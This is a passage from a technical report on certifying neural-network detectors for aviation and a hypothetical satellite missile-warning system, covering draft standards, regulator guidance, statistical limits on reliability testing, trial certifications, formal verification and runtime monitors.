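The standard has not been published. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target. By the time of that presentation, SAE's first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its June 2026 annual report. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft due on 31 December, with a committee meeting planned for 7 December. Companion reports, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

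The draft follows the W closely and covers both aircraft and ground systems for air traffic. The first edition will apply only to frozen models trained on labelled examples. It goes up to Level C and the equivalent grades for ground systems, so developers can't use it if the safety assessment gives a model a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors, both of which matter a great deal in missile warning.

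An industry standard can serve as a means of complying with a regulation only if the regulator accepts it, according to a glossary from The Air Current. Publication alone therefore won't make this standard usable for certification. No authority is publicly known to have accepted it, and its text is not yet final.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both main regulators have reservations about the draft standard. EASA worries that it will arrive too late to support the agency's new rules, and wants its contents to reflect experience from a wide range of projects. The FAA has a more basic concern, that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deliver.

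### Rules in Europe, case-by-case decisions in the United States

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation through rulemaking task RMT.0742. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers models trained with or without labelled examples.

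Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) opened a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

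The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles rather than detailed requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise seven of them. The FAA intends to use existing rules unless they are clearly inadequate, begin with low-risk uses, and approve "learned" models, which are frozen, before "learning" ones, which keep changing. It also holds designers responsible for what a model does and warns against treating AI as a person.

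The FAA settles new questions through *issue papers*, which record what evidence it will accept for a particular project. It used one for the Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes. In meetings with industry, the FAA has also said it expects evidence about a delivered model, including its precision, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Applicants would also have to show that their data cover all valid inputs and describe how the model behaves outside its domain.

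Both regulators are still developing guidance, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also notes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### A sample domain for a launch detector

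European aviation law excludes military aircraft, so a defence ministry would have to adopt EASA's process by choice. Three engineers at Airbus Defence and Space, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, applied EASA's W-shaped process and a draft of ED-324 to two hypothetical networks in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*. One network finds aircraft waiting to refuel behind a tanker, and the other recognises military targets in infrared images from a drone. For the drone images, they specified times of day, five kinds of terrain in equal shares, and decoys in 10 percent of them.

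An operational design domain for a satellite launch detector could follow the same pattern. All the values here are invented.

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Missile type | 12 named types of ballistic missile |
| Background | Sea, bare land, forest, snow or ice, cloud |
| Lighting | Day, twilight, night |
| Viewing angle from the vertical | 0–25°, 25–50°, 50–75° |
| Missile altitude | From 10 km, or 15 km over thick cloud, until the engines stop |
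| Launches in view at once | 1 to 5 |
| Sensor condition | Noise within calibration limits, no more than 1 percent of pixels dead |

A matching data requirement might read:

> The test set shall contain at least 20 real launches for each combination of missile type, background, lighting and viewing angle. All images of one launch shall belong to the same data set. A source other than the infrared sensor shall confirm each label.

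The second sentence prevents developers from testing a detector on launches that also appear in its training data. The rule from de Cacqueray and colleagues would allow this because it requires only that each *image* belong to a single data set, and two nearly identical images taken a second apart count as different images. The third sentence keeps the infrared system's past mistakes from being treated as correct.

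The requirement in the first sentence is the hardest to meet. There are 12 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 540 combinations, so the test set needs 10,800 launches, or 20 per combination. If satellites detected 500 launches a year, collecting that many would take more than 21 years, even if they were spread evenly over the combinations.

EASA suggests evaluating performance on every pair of conditions, which requires fewer tests. As few as 60 well-chosen launches could match each missile type with each background and cover all the other pairs among these four conditions. But that would leave 480 of the 540 combinations untested, and a detector might fail only on a particular missile over cloud at twilight. EASA also wants the test data to cover the whole domain, but doesn't set a minimum number of examples for each part of it.

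### Where the sample breaks down

Nobody has recorded a missile attack on North America, so the most relevant data don't exist, however many years of records developers collect. They have to use test flights and space launches instead, which mostly take place one at a time, from known sites and at planned times. Developers can't correct for this by adjusting the mix of examples, because an attacker would choose the missiles, the hour and the weather, so there is no right mix to match.

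Real launches are also easy to use up, because developers may need a new test set each time they improve a detector in response to its test results. A programme that delivers software as often as FORGE could run out of unseen launches long before it finished improving its detector.

The first row of the table raises a different problem. An airline can keep a landing aid within its domain by using it only at approved airports, but a warning system has to detect new missiles as well as known ones. A domain that lists only known types leaves out the launch that might matter most, and nobody can meet the data requirement for one that covers "any ballistic missile". EASA's allowance for a narrow domain partly solves this, because a conventional detector could handle launches of unlisted types. However, the system would have to recognise those launches, and a neural network may give an unfamiliar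 plume a high confidence score.

Simulation could fill many of the 540 boxes. EASA permits test sets made entirely of simulated data for *surrogate models*, which are networks that imitate an accurate but slow simulation. For these networks, the simulation's output is the right answer by definition. A launch detector, however, has to match the real world. If one simulator produces both the training and the test images, a high score may show only that the detector has learned the simulator. The two sets would still pass EASA's test of independence because they would share no images.

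Developers could instead train on simulated launches and save the real ones for testing. A low score on the real launches would then expose faults in the simulator, but only for missiles whose flights have been observed. Real data are scarce even for much easier tasks. In the refuelling example, de Cacqueray and colleagues judged the real images insufficient for a network that only had to find F-15s and F-16s, so they added simulated ones.

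The table lists only peacetime backgrounds. In a war, the sensor might also see burning fuel depots, smoke, explosions and dozens of launches at once. Developers could add "large fires" as a sixth background, bringing the total to 648 combinations, but they would be guessing what such fires look like from orbit next to a rising missile. De Cacqueray and colleagues warn that military conditions can change fast enough to leave both the domain and the model out of date. Secrecy makes this worse, because a customer may be unable to tell the developers the real operating conditions. The researchers suggest involving the customer in training and updating the model often, but add that such frequent updates might require changes to the draft standard.

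### Bounded tasks and unbounded errors

Despite these problems, de Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the process could work for both of their examples. The process is most convincing when engineers can measure the domain, real data are plentiful and another safeguard catches mistakes. Some missile warning tasks meet these conditions. For example, a network could be used only to label probable sun glint for the operators, while a conventional detector continues to examine every image. Engineers can calculate the positions of the Sun and the satellite exactly, so ordinary software can check each time that they are within the domain. New examples of glint arrive every day. A wrong label could mislead an operator, but it couldn't delete a detection.

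SAE International and EUROCAE similarly defend their standard by arguing that developers still have to carry out the usual safety assessment, and that the limits on criticality and on learning in service keep machine learning out of the most dangerous functions. This argument is reasonable for a bounded task at Level C or D.

Developers could complete every step in the guidance and still not know how often the model will be wrong outside its data. EASA acknowledges that the mathematical limits it asks for are often too loose to be useful for large networks, unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. Cima and colleagues say an "essential prerequisite" for any performance guarantee is that inputs in service follow the same distribution as those in development. Robustness tests can sample a few strange inputs, but a good result on those doesn't limit the error on the rest.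 The FAA's emphasis on the delivered model would produce better evidence within the domain, but nobody can measure the expected error for conditions without data.

DO-178C doesn't limit the error rate of conventional software either, but engineers can at least predict from a coded detector's rules how it will treat an unfamiliar missile. Learning assurance gives them no equivalent way to predict how a trained detector will treat one.

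According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a model in service "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, and they equate safety with meeting performance thresholds. By that measure, a launch detector is correct if it meets its requirements within its domain. If an enemy fired a type of missile outside that domain and the detector missed it, the detector would still have met its certified requirements.

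## What testing can and cannot show about very rare failures

An assessor who can't work out a network's behaviour by reading it could run it for a long time and count its mistakes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that only statistical analysis can show how well a recognition model works, because the model contains no rules that derive its answers from the pixels. But rarer failures require longer tests, and testing for the failure rates that safety standards set can take longer than recorded history.

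### Why standards don't rely on testing alone

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would need to observe a very rare failure. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

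Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rate of improvement in six experimental programs and calculated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) described similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

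Standards therefore also require controlled development, but that is weak evidence too. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion of a company's development method, and all ten systems built with it have been reliable enough. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance that the next system will also be reliable enough is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 percent. Few companies have even that much evidence, because nobody has confirmed that their earlier systems were that reliable.

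Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, contrast DO-178C, which rejects statistical estimates of software failure rates, with IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing alongside other techniques. Under either standard, a learned detector depends more heavily on testing than conventional software does, because much of the evidence from its development reveals little about its behaviour.

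### The rule of three

Suppose a detector raises false alarms at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it raises none in *n* hours is

*P*(no failures) = e^(−*λn*)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, set this probability to 5 percent:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, after *n* hours of testing without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour. If the true rate were higher, a test of that length would finish without a failure less than one time in twenty. Similarly, if a system detects all *n* launches in a test, the upper bound on its probability of missing a launch is about 3/*n*.

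| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failures | Time for one system |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10⁻⁵ false alarms per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| At most 10⁻⁷ false alarms per hour | 30 million hours | 3,420 years |
| At most 10⁻⁹ false alarms per hour | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |
| At most 1 launch missed in 100 | 300 launches | 7 months |
| At most 1 launch missed in 1,000 | 3,000 launches | 6 years |
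| At most 1 launch missed in 10,000 | 30,000 launches | 60 years |

The last three rows assume 500 launches a year, an invented figure. The hours for the two stricter rates match those in an annex to IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce. One failure during the test raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so the test for 10⁻⁵ would take 54 years instead of 34. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program and must start the test again.

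Airlines can accumulate operating hours faster by flying many aircraft, but running a thousand copies of a detector doesn't help a warning system, because they all give the same answer to the same image. Several satellites do see different scenes, but a false alarm from any one of them is a false alarm for the whole system. Four satellites therefore produce four satellite-years of data each year, but only one year of evidence about how often the system raises false alarms.

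### Testing in the right conditions

The rule of three assumes that testing covers the same conditions as operation, in the same proportions. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing. The rule of three would then put its failure rate at no more than about one in 16 months, even though it was certain to fail the next day. Similarly, testing a detector from March to August would not cover the angles of sunlight that occur in December. An attacker who chose the conditions could make the mismatch worse.

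Daniels and Tudor cite such cases as reasons to distrust failure rates for software in general. Butler and Finelli treat these rates as meaningful because the inputs vary unpredictably, even though the program doesn't. The leap-year example is still a good reason to check what a test left out before trusting its result.

### False alarms and missed attacks

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not in all. The false alarm rate of a missile warning detector is a good candidate for quantification. Engineers can replay years of recorded infrared data through a new detector much faster than real time and count how often it reports a launch that didn't happen. They need recordings that weren't used in training and an independent record of the real launches.

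Ten years of recordings without a false alarm would support a claim of no more than one every 3.3 years, which falls short of even the lowest IEC 61508 level. If usable recordings existed for all 56 years of the Defense Support Program, replaying them without a false alarm would support a claim of no more than one every 19 years, which is just within that level. But the older satellites had different sensors, so their data would be weaker evidence about a detector for the newer ones.

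No missile attack on North America has occurred, so for missed attacks *n* is zero and the rule of three gives no limit. Launches recorded in peacetime can't substitute for attack data.

Engineers can test for missed attacks fairly quickly by simulating attacks. Butler and Finelli noted that their argument does not apply to systems that rarely receive inputs but can process them quickly in a test. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to support their one-in-a-billion target. An attack detector resembles such a system. If each simulated attack took a minute, 30,000 of them would take three weeks, enough to support a claim of one miss in 10,000.

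But the claim would be about simulated attacks. To allow cautiously for a doubtful assumption, Littlewood and Strigini suggest supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. An assessor who was 95 percent sure that the simulator represented attacks faithfully could then claim no better than a 5 percent chance of a miss, even after a billion simulations. This may be too harsh, since a detector might work on real attacks even if the simulator is poor, but running more simulations can't show whether it would. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), writing that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible and that doubts about the test equipment and how it checks answers had become more important.

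They also denied setting a universal limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, which could support a good estimate of a detector's false alarm rate but no estimate of how often it misses attacks.

### Generalisation bounds

A *generalisation bound* is a mathematical limit on how often a model will be wrong on new data, given its performance on the data used to train it. EASA asks developers for one. For a detector that gets all *N* training examples right, a simple bound with 95 percent confidence is

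error rate ≤ (ln *M* + ln 20)/*N*

where *M* is the number of different detectors that training could have produced. Since ln 20 is about 3, the formula becomes the rule of three when *M* is 1, meaning that the engineers had settled on the detector before seeing the data. The term ln *M* allows for luck. If training can choose among enough detectors, it may find one that fits the examples by chance.

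Suppose a network has a million weights, and a computer stores each in 32 bits. There are then 2^(32,000,000) possible networks, and ln *M* is about 22 million. With a million training images, the bound is

(22,000,000 + 3)/1,000,000 ≈ 22

An error rate can't exceed 1, so an upper limit of 22 is uninformative. Lowering the limit to one error in 100 would take 2.2 billion images.

If engineers could compress the trained network into 100,000 bits, using a method they had chosen beforehand, ln *M* would fall to about 69,000 and the bound would tighten to 7 percent. That bound is meaningful, but far looser than the one false alarm in 360 million images needed to reach SIL 1.

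Supporting that rate with a separate test set would take about 1.1 billion images, or 34 years of data at one image a second, whereas the simple bound for the uncompressed network would need about 250 million years of training data. Both calculations also assume that the images are independent samples of what the detector will see in service, but images taken a second apart are not independent.

The formula also shows how much reusing a test set weakens the bound. If engineers test 1,000 finished detectors on the same images and pick one that makes no mistakes, *M* is 1,000 and the bound rises from 3/*N* to 9.9/*N*.

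### Counting what the assessor already knows

The rule of three uses only the test results. An assessor usually knows more, such as how the developers worked and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge, expressed as a *prior* probability, with the test results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify all those numbers.

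Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) helped to develop *conservative Bayesian inference* in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor makes only one or two limited statements, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

For example, suppose an assessor has confidence *a* that a detector raises no more than *ε* false alarms per hour, and wants to show that the rate is below a looser limit, *b*. In the worst case, a good detector has a rate of exactly *ε* and a bad one has a rate just above *b*, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After *n* hours without a false alarm, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below *b* is at least

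*a*e^(−*εn*) / [*a*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *a*)e^(−*bn*)]

If *ε* is 10⁻⁶ and *b* is 10⁻⁵, an assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence reaches 95 percent after 9.5 years of testing, compared with 34 years under the rule of three. An assessor who starts with 50 percent needs 37 years, and one who starts with 95 percent needs no testing. Most of the saving comes from the prior, so someone has to justify the prior.

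A prior of 90 percent would be hard to defend for a learned detector. A high prior is easier to defend for conventional software, whose developers can point to code reviews, formal analysis and a record of similar products.

Conservative assumptions can also lengthen the test. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many successes would make an assessor 99 percent sure that software would handle its next 46 demands. An assessor who considered every failure probability equally likely beforehand needed 4,602 successes, while one who made only three broad statements consistent with that view needed 46,861.

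Their later work applies the method to classifiers in self-driving cars and treats false alarms and misses separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that a log that counts failures without recording their type can make an assessor dangerously optimistic. After one failure, an assessor using such a log could regain 95 percent confidence by observing enough further successes. An assessor who knew the type of failure could never regain it if they couldn't rule out that a good classifier would almost never make that type of error.

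They also considered assessors who doubt that successive results are independent. A long run without failures at first increases such an assessor's confidence but eventually reduces it towards zero, because a very long quiet period may mean only that the conditions that cause failures haven't occurred. Decades of peace could similarly mislead the assessor of a missile detector.

### When the model keeps changing

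All these calculations apply to a single version of a detector. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant updates, which include further training and a new decision threshold. If developers retrained a detector every three months, each version would have at most 2,190 hours in service. A record of no false alarms over that time would support a claim of no more than one false alarm a month.

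An assessor might try to carry over the previous version's record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examined this for software that its makers believe to be an improvement. If the old version is known to fail on a fraction *p* of demands, and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, the new version's expected probability of failure before any testing could be as high as

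1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

With *p* at one in 1,000 and *c* at 99 percent, the result is 0.011, or one in 91. Most of that comes from the 1 percent doubt, because in the worst case a new version that isn't as good as the old one always fails. A few hundred test launches would expose a detector that always failed, but not one that had become slightly worse in rare conditions.

Old evidence can replace a little new testing when only the operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) found that, for a self-driving car moving from winter to summer conditions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones, and that adding more winter scenarios helped less and less. The paper leaves software changes for future work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says it is probably infeasible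 to use data from earlier versions of a machine learning component to support a reliability claim, because engineers can't explain the model well enough to know what has changed.

Running a new version in *shadow mode*, where it processes live data but can't affect the system, would gather evidence safely. *CUBICS* (2026) describes this as a common part of assuring machine learning systems. Shadow mode doesn't gather evidence any faster, though, and a version that spent 9.5 years in it would be obsolete before entering service.

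Replaying recordings is more practical for false alarms, because each new version can be run through the whole archive quickly. The archive would have to stay hidden from the developers so that they couldn't train the next version on it. There is no such archive for missed attacks, so each retrained version would have to be tested in the simulator again, and the assessor would still have the same doubts about the simulator.

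## Trial certifications and formal proofs of neural networks in aviation

Testing only samples a network's behaviour, but two other kinds of evidence could supplement testing. Several teams have tried to make a certification argument for an actual network, which shows where the argument is weak. Computer scientists have also found ways to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. Most public examples of both come from aviation.

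### A network that reads airport signs

For *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a prototype network that finds runway and taxiway signs in images from an aircraft's camera. They described three products that could use it. The first reads the signs aloud, and they put it at Level D because the pilot can still see the signs. The second warns the pilot about signs such as "do not enter" and brakes if the pilot doesn't react, and they put it at Level C. The third steers an aircraft with no pilot and would be at Level B or A.

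For the Level D version, the team used 500 flight-simulator images of four airports and kept 30 percent for testing. They also tested the network on about 50 real frames from sources such as YouTube videos of taxiing aircraft. The network had to find at least 95 percent of the signs, and it found more than 99 percent. The team, not a regulator, then went through DO-178C's development and verification objectives for Level D and concluded that developers could meet them all.

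The study is better evidence for the process than for the network's reliability. If each real image counts as one trial, even a perfect score on 50 images would show only that the error rate is probably no more than 6 percent, by the rule of three, which isn't enough to confirm the 95 percent requirement on real signs. The team also retrained the network several times after studying its test failures, so the simulated test images influenced the design.

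The scoring would need to change for missile warning. In darkness or poor visibility, the team accepted either a correct detection or no detection. A missile detector could pass such a test even if it missed every launch through thick cloud.

### Two networks that check each other

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues later attempted Level C for the version that can brake. They added a second network with a different design. A different person built it in a different programming language and trained it on images from a different simulator. A conventional program compares the two networks' outputs and marks the result as invalid if they report different types of sign or place the sign in boxes that overlap too little.

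The team argued that two dissimilar networks at Level D can support a function at Level C. They analysed 23 objectives, met 14 directly and covered four by testing the models instead of the final program. They justified the other five, which include traceability and statement coverage, by citing the two-network design.

For those five objectives, the design relies on the assumption that the two networks won't make the same mistake, instead of on evidence about each network. The team took sensible steps to keep the networks different, but they reported only how closely the two boxes matched and not how often both networks were wrong at the same time. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs also had different authors, and many of their failures still coincided.

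The comparison also causes the system to withhold its output some of the time. The team measured overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the output available more than 95 percent of the time. At that limit, two boxes of equal size can pass even if they share slightly less than half their area. A stricter limit would catch more errors but block more correct answers. A pilot who loses the output can look out of the window, but a missile detector that withheld its answer on 5 percent of 500 launches a year would give no answer for 25 launches.

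The system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, but its Level C data requirements call for images taken from 10 to 16 metres. The figures are illustrative, but a regulator would presumably ask the team to change one of them. The team left the version for pilotless aircraft to future work.

### Projects with regulators

Daedalean has worked more closely with regulators. Cima and colleagues describe its two projects with EASA. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and studied a network that guides landings from camera images. The second ended in May 2021 and studied one that spots other aircraft. Both projects produced methods but no approvals, and the second report carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of future certification.

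The FAA also studied landing guidance with Daedalean, including in flight tests, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*. The FAA published a report on the work in 2022. A timeline from Daedalean shows that the FAA released an issue paper that April and EASA released a similar document, with the certification of a specific product still to come. Flight tests can show that a network works on the runways and in the weather tested, but neither project established how often it would fail in other conditions.

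Daedalean's first product for certification is a traffic detector, called PilotEye on aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista on helicopters. It alerts pilots to hazards such as gliders and birds, and backs up existing traffic-avoidance systems. Both versions are aimed at Level C. In June 2025 the trade magazine AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that certification was expected by the end of the year. *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) reports the same target from the company's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur. AOPA, a US pilots' association, describes PilotEye as going through certification, and no approval is publicly known. Gouverneur also described "non-certified military markets" as a proving ground, so armed forces may use such networks before any civil regulator approves them.

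The first learned component to win approval is probably in Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System, which warns pilots who may be about to run off the end of a runway. In December 2025 ANAC (2025), Brazil's aviation regulator, announced a special condition (a rule for features that existing regulations don't cover) on neural networks and machine learning, and linked it to its approval of this system. EASA approved the system for Embraer's E2 jets in July 2026. The evidence that the system contains a trained model comes mainly from ANAC, because AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms". Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* adds some support by naming runway overrun systems as a likely first use of AI for EASA to certify.

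The Embraer system monitors the aircraft's condition and calculates its landing performance in real time, according to Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026). This task is relatively easy because engineers know the physics of stopping an aircraft and can check the system's predictions against every landing. They have no similar record of missile attacks for checking a warning system.

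### Proving a property of a network

*Formal verification* can cover a whole range of inputs at once. Engineers write a property that consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the output must then satisfy. A program called a solver looks for an input that meets the first condition but whose output violates the second. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, it returns that input as a *counterexample*. The solver can also run out of time, leaving the property neither proved nor disproved.

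The two-neuron detector in the discussion of DO-178C passed every coverage measure despite missing very bright missiles. Suppose its engineers want it to report a launch whenever brightness *b* and climb rate *c* are both between 0.8 and 1:

for all *b* and *c* from 0.8 to 1, score(*b*, *c*) > 0.2

A solver could check this property in four steps:

1. It calculates the range of each neuron. The first neuron's output lies between 0.6 and 1, and the second's between 0 and 0.1.
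2. It combines the worst values. The second neuron has a weight of −10, so the score is at least 0.6 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.4. This bound is too low to prove the property, but it is also too pessimistic, because the two worst values occur at different brightnesses.
3. It splits the problem at a brightness of 0.9, where the second neuron switches on. Up to 0.9, that neuron gives 0 and the score is at least 0.6, so the property holds.
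4. Above 0.9, the score is *c* + 8 − 9*b*. At *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.8, the score is −0.2 and the detector reports nothing. The solver returns this input as a counterexample.

If the engineers changed the weight from −10 to 0, the solver could prove the whole property.

Larger networks are harder to verify because each neuron that can be on or off may double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Solvers avoid examining most of them by calculating bounds that rule out many cases at once.

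### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table.

Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 hidden neurons, in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 weights. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

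In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a solver called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they checked. Another was that if the aircraft are well separated vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network either repeats that advice or advises "clear of conflict". Reluplex found a counterexample to this property.

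ACAS Xu suits this method unusually well. It has only five inputs, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation by giving a range for each one, and a single proof can cover a large share of the possible encounters. The original table also serves as a specification, because it gives the right advice for each situation it contains. But proving ten properties doesn't establish that the advice is right in situations those properties don't cover.

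### What today's verifiers can handle

Verifiers can now attempt much larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular and nine additional sets of problems. These still included the ACAS Xu networks, but also networks that classify small photographs, and VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also calculates bounds and splits cases, but does so on graphics processors.

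The tools don't solve every problem they attempt. The time limits for each set of problems add up to no more than six hours, and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if they can reproduce it by running the network on the counterexample. A certifier could check a counterexample the same way, but could accept a proof only by trusting the tool that produced it.

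The number of pixels alone therefore doesn't rule out proofs about an infrared detector. The more serious limit is the range of images that a proof covers. Proofs about image networks usually establish *local robustness*, which means that no change of up to a small amount *ε* in each pixel of a particular image alters the network's answer. Engineers might prove that sensor noise of up to 1 percent per pixel could not make the network miss one recorded launch. But thin cloud in front of the same missile could change many pixels by far more than 1 percent, so the proof wouldn't cover that case.

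A network can also be robust without being correct. One that output "no launch" for every image would be perfectly robust. To prove that a detector finds every missile, engineers would need a formal definition of which images show a missile plume. If they had one, they could use it as the detector or to build a reference table like the one for ACAS Xu.

Engineers can write some useful properties without defining a plume. For example, they could require that making a spot brighter never cancels a launch report. Checking this rule would expose the fault in the two-neuron detector, but the rule might be wrong for a real detector, because an extremely bright spot could be sunlight or a fire. NNV, another tool in the competition, has a method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

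### A simple monitor beside the network

Engineers can prove little about a large network, so they often add a simpler program, called a *runtime monitor*, and base the safety argument on that. The monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs during operation. If it finds a problem, it blocks the output or switches to a backup. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes how to limit a complex function this way.

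A monitor works best when it can easily detect a dangerous output and has a safe alternative. If a network is flying an aircraft, for example, a few lines of code can check the bank angle and switch to an ordinary autopilot when it gets too steep. The program that compares the two sign-reading networks is a weaker monitor because it can detect that they disagree but can't determine which is right, and it misses any error that both make.

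Dmitriev and colleagues also suggest recording the range of values that each neuron produces on normal images, then flagging any image that produces a value outside that range. In both coverage tests of the two-neuron detector, the second neuron's output was 0. A monitor based on those tests would flag an image with a brightness of 1, which raises that output to 0.1. But if the normal images had included bright glare, 0.1 would have been within the recorded range and the monitor would not have flagged the image. Dmitriev and colleagues say the method needs further evaluation.

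In missile warning, a conventional monitor could make several checks:

| Check | What it could catch | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is calibrated and has few dead pixels | False reports from a faulty sensor | Mistakes on clean images |
| The Sun and viewing angle are within tested limits | Use of the network in untested lighting | An unfamiliar missile in familiar lighting |
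| The network answers on time | A crashed or stalled program | A wrong answer that arrives on time |
| The reported object moves like a rocket | Fires and other stationary heat sources | A space launch that the network reports as an attack |
| Every very bright spot has a report or an explanation | Missed detections of bright missiles | Missed detections of faint missiles |

The check on movement takes time because a missile accelerating at 20 metres per second squared travels only 1 kilometre in its first ten seconds, compared with 36 kilometres in its first minute. Waiting a minute would make the check more reliable but use up part of a flight that may last less than thirty minutes.

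Only the last check in the table looks for launches the network has missed. To find them, the monitor has to examine the images itself, which makes it a conventional detector. The safety argument would then depend on that detector, as in the arrangement Bye suggests for reactors. But developers would want a network mainly for the faint missiles that a conventional detector can't detect, and the monitor wouldn't catch those if the network missed them.

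## Making neural network inference repeatable on certifiable hardware

Running a trained network on new data is called *inference*. A proof or test result describes a network as it ran on the engineers' computer, and applies in service only if the operational computer does the same arithmetic. The answer also has to arrive in time. Engineers use the word "deterministic" for several properties that a launch detector could have separately:

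- *Repeatability*: one computer always gives the same output for the same image.
- *Agreement between machines*: different computers give the same output for the same image.
- *Bounded time*: the detector always answers within a known time.
- *Correctness*: the answer is right.

Only the first three concern determinism, and a detector with all three can still miss every launch through thick cloud. Engineers know how to achieve them, though usually with some loss of speed.

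### How rounding changes a verdict

A frozen network always uses the same weights, but it may not add its numbers in the same order. In exact arithmetic the order wouldn't matter. Computers often store each number in 32 bits, which keeps only about seven significant digits, and they round after every addition. Near 100 million, the numbers that fit this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

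(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

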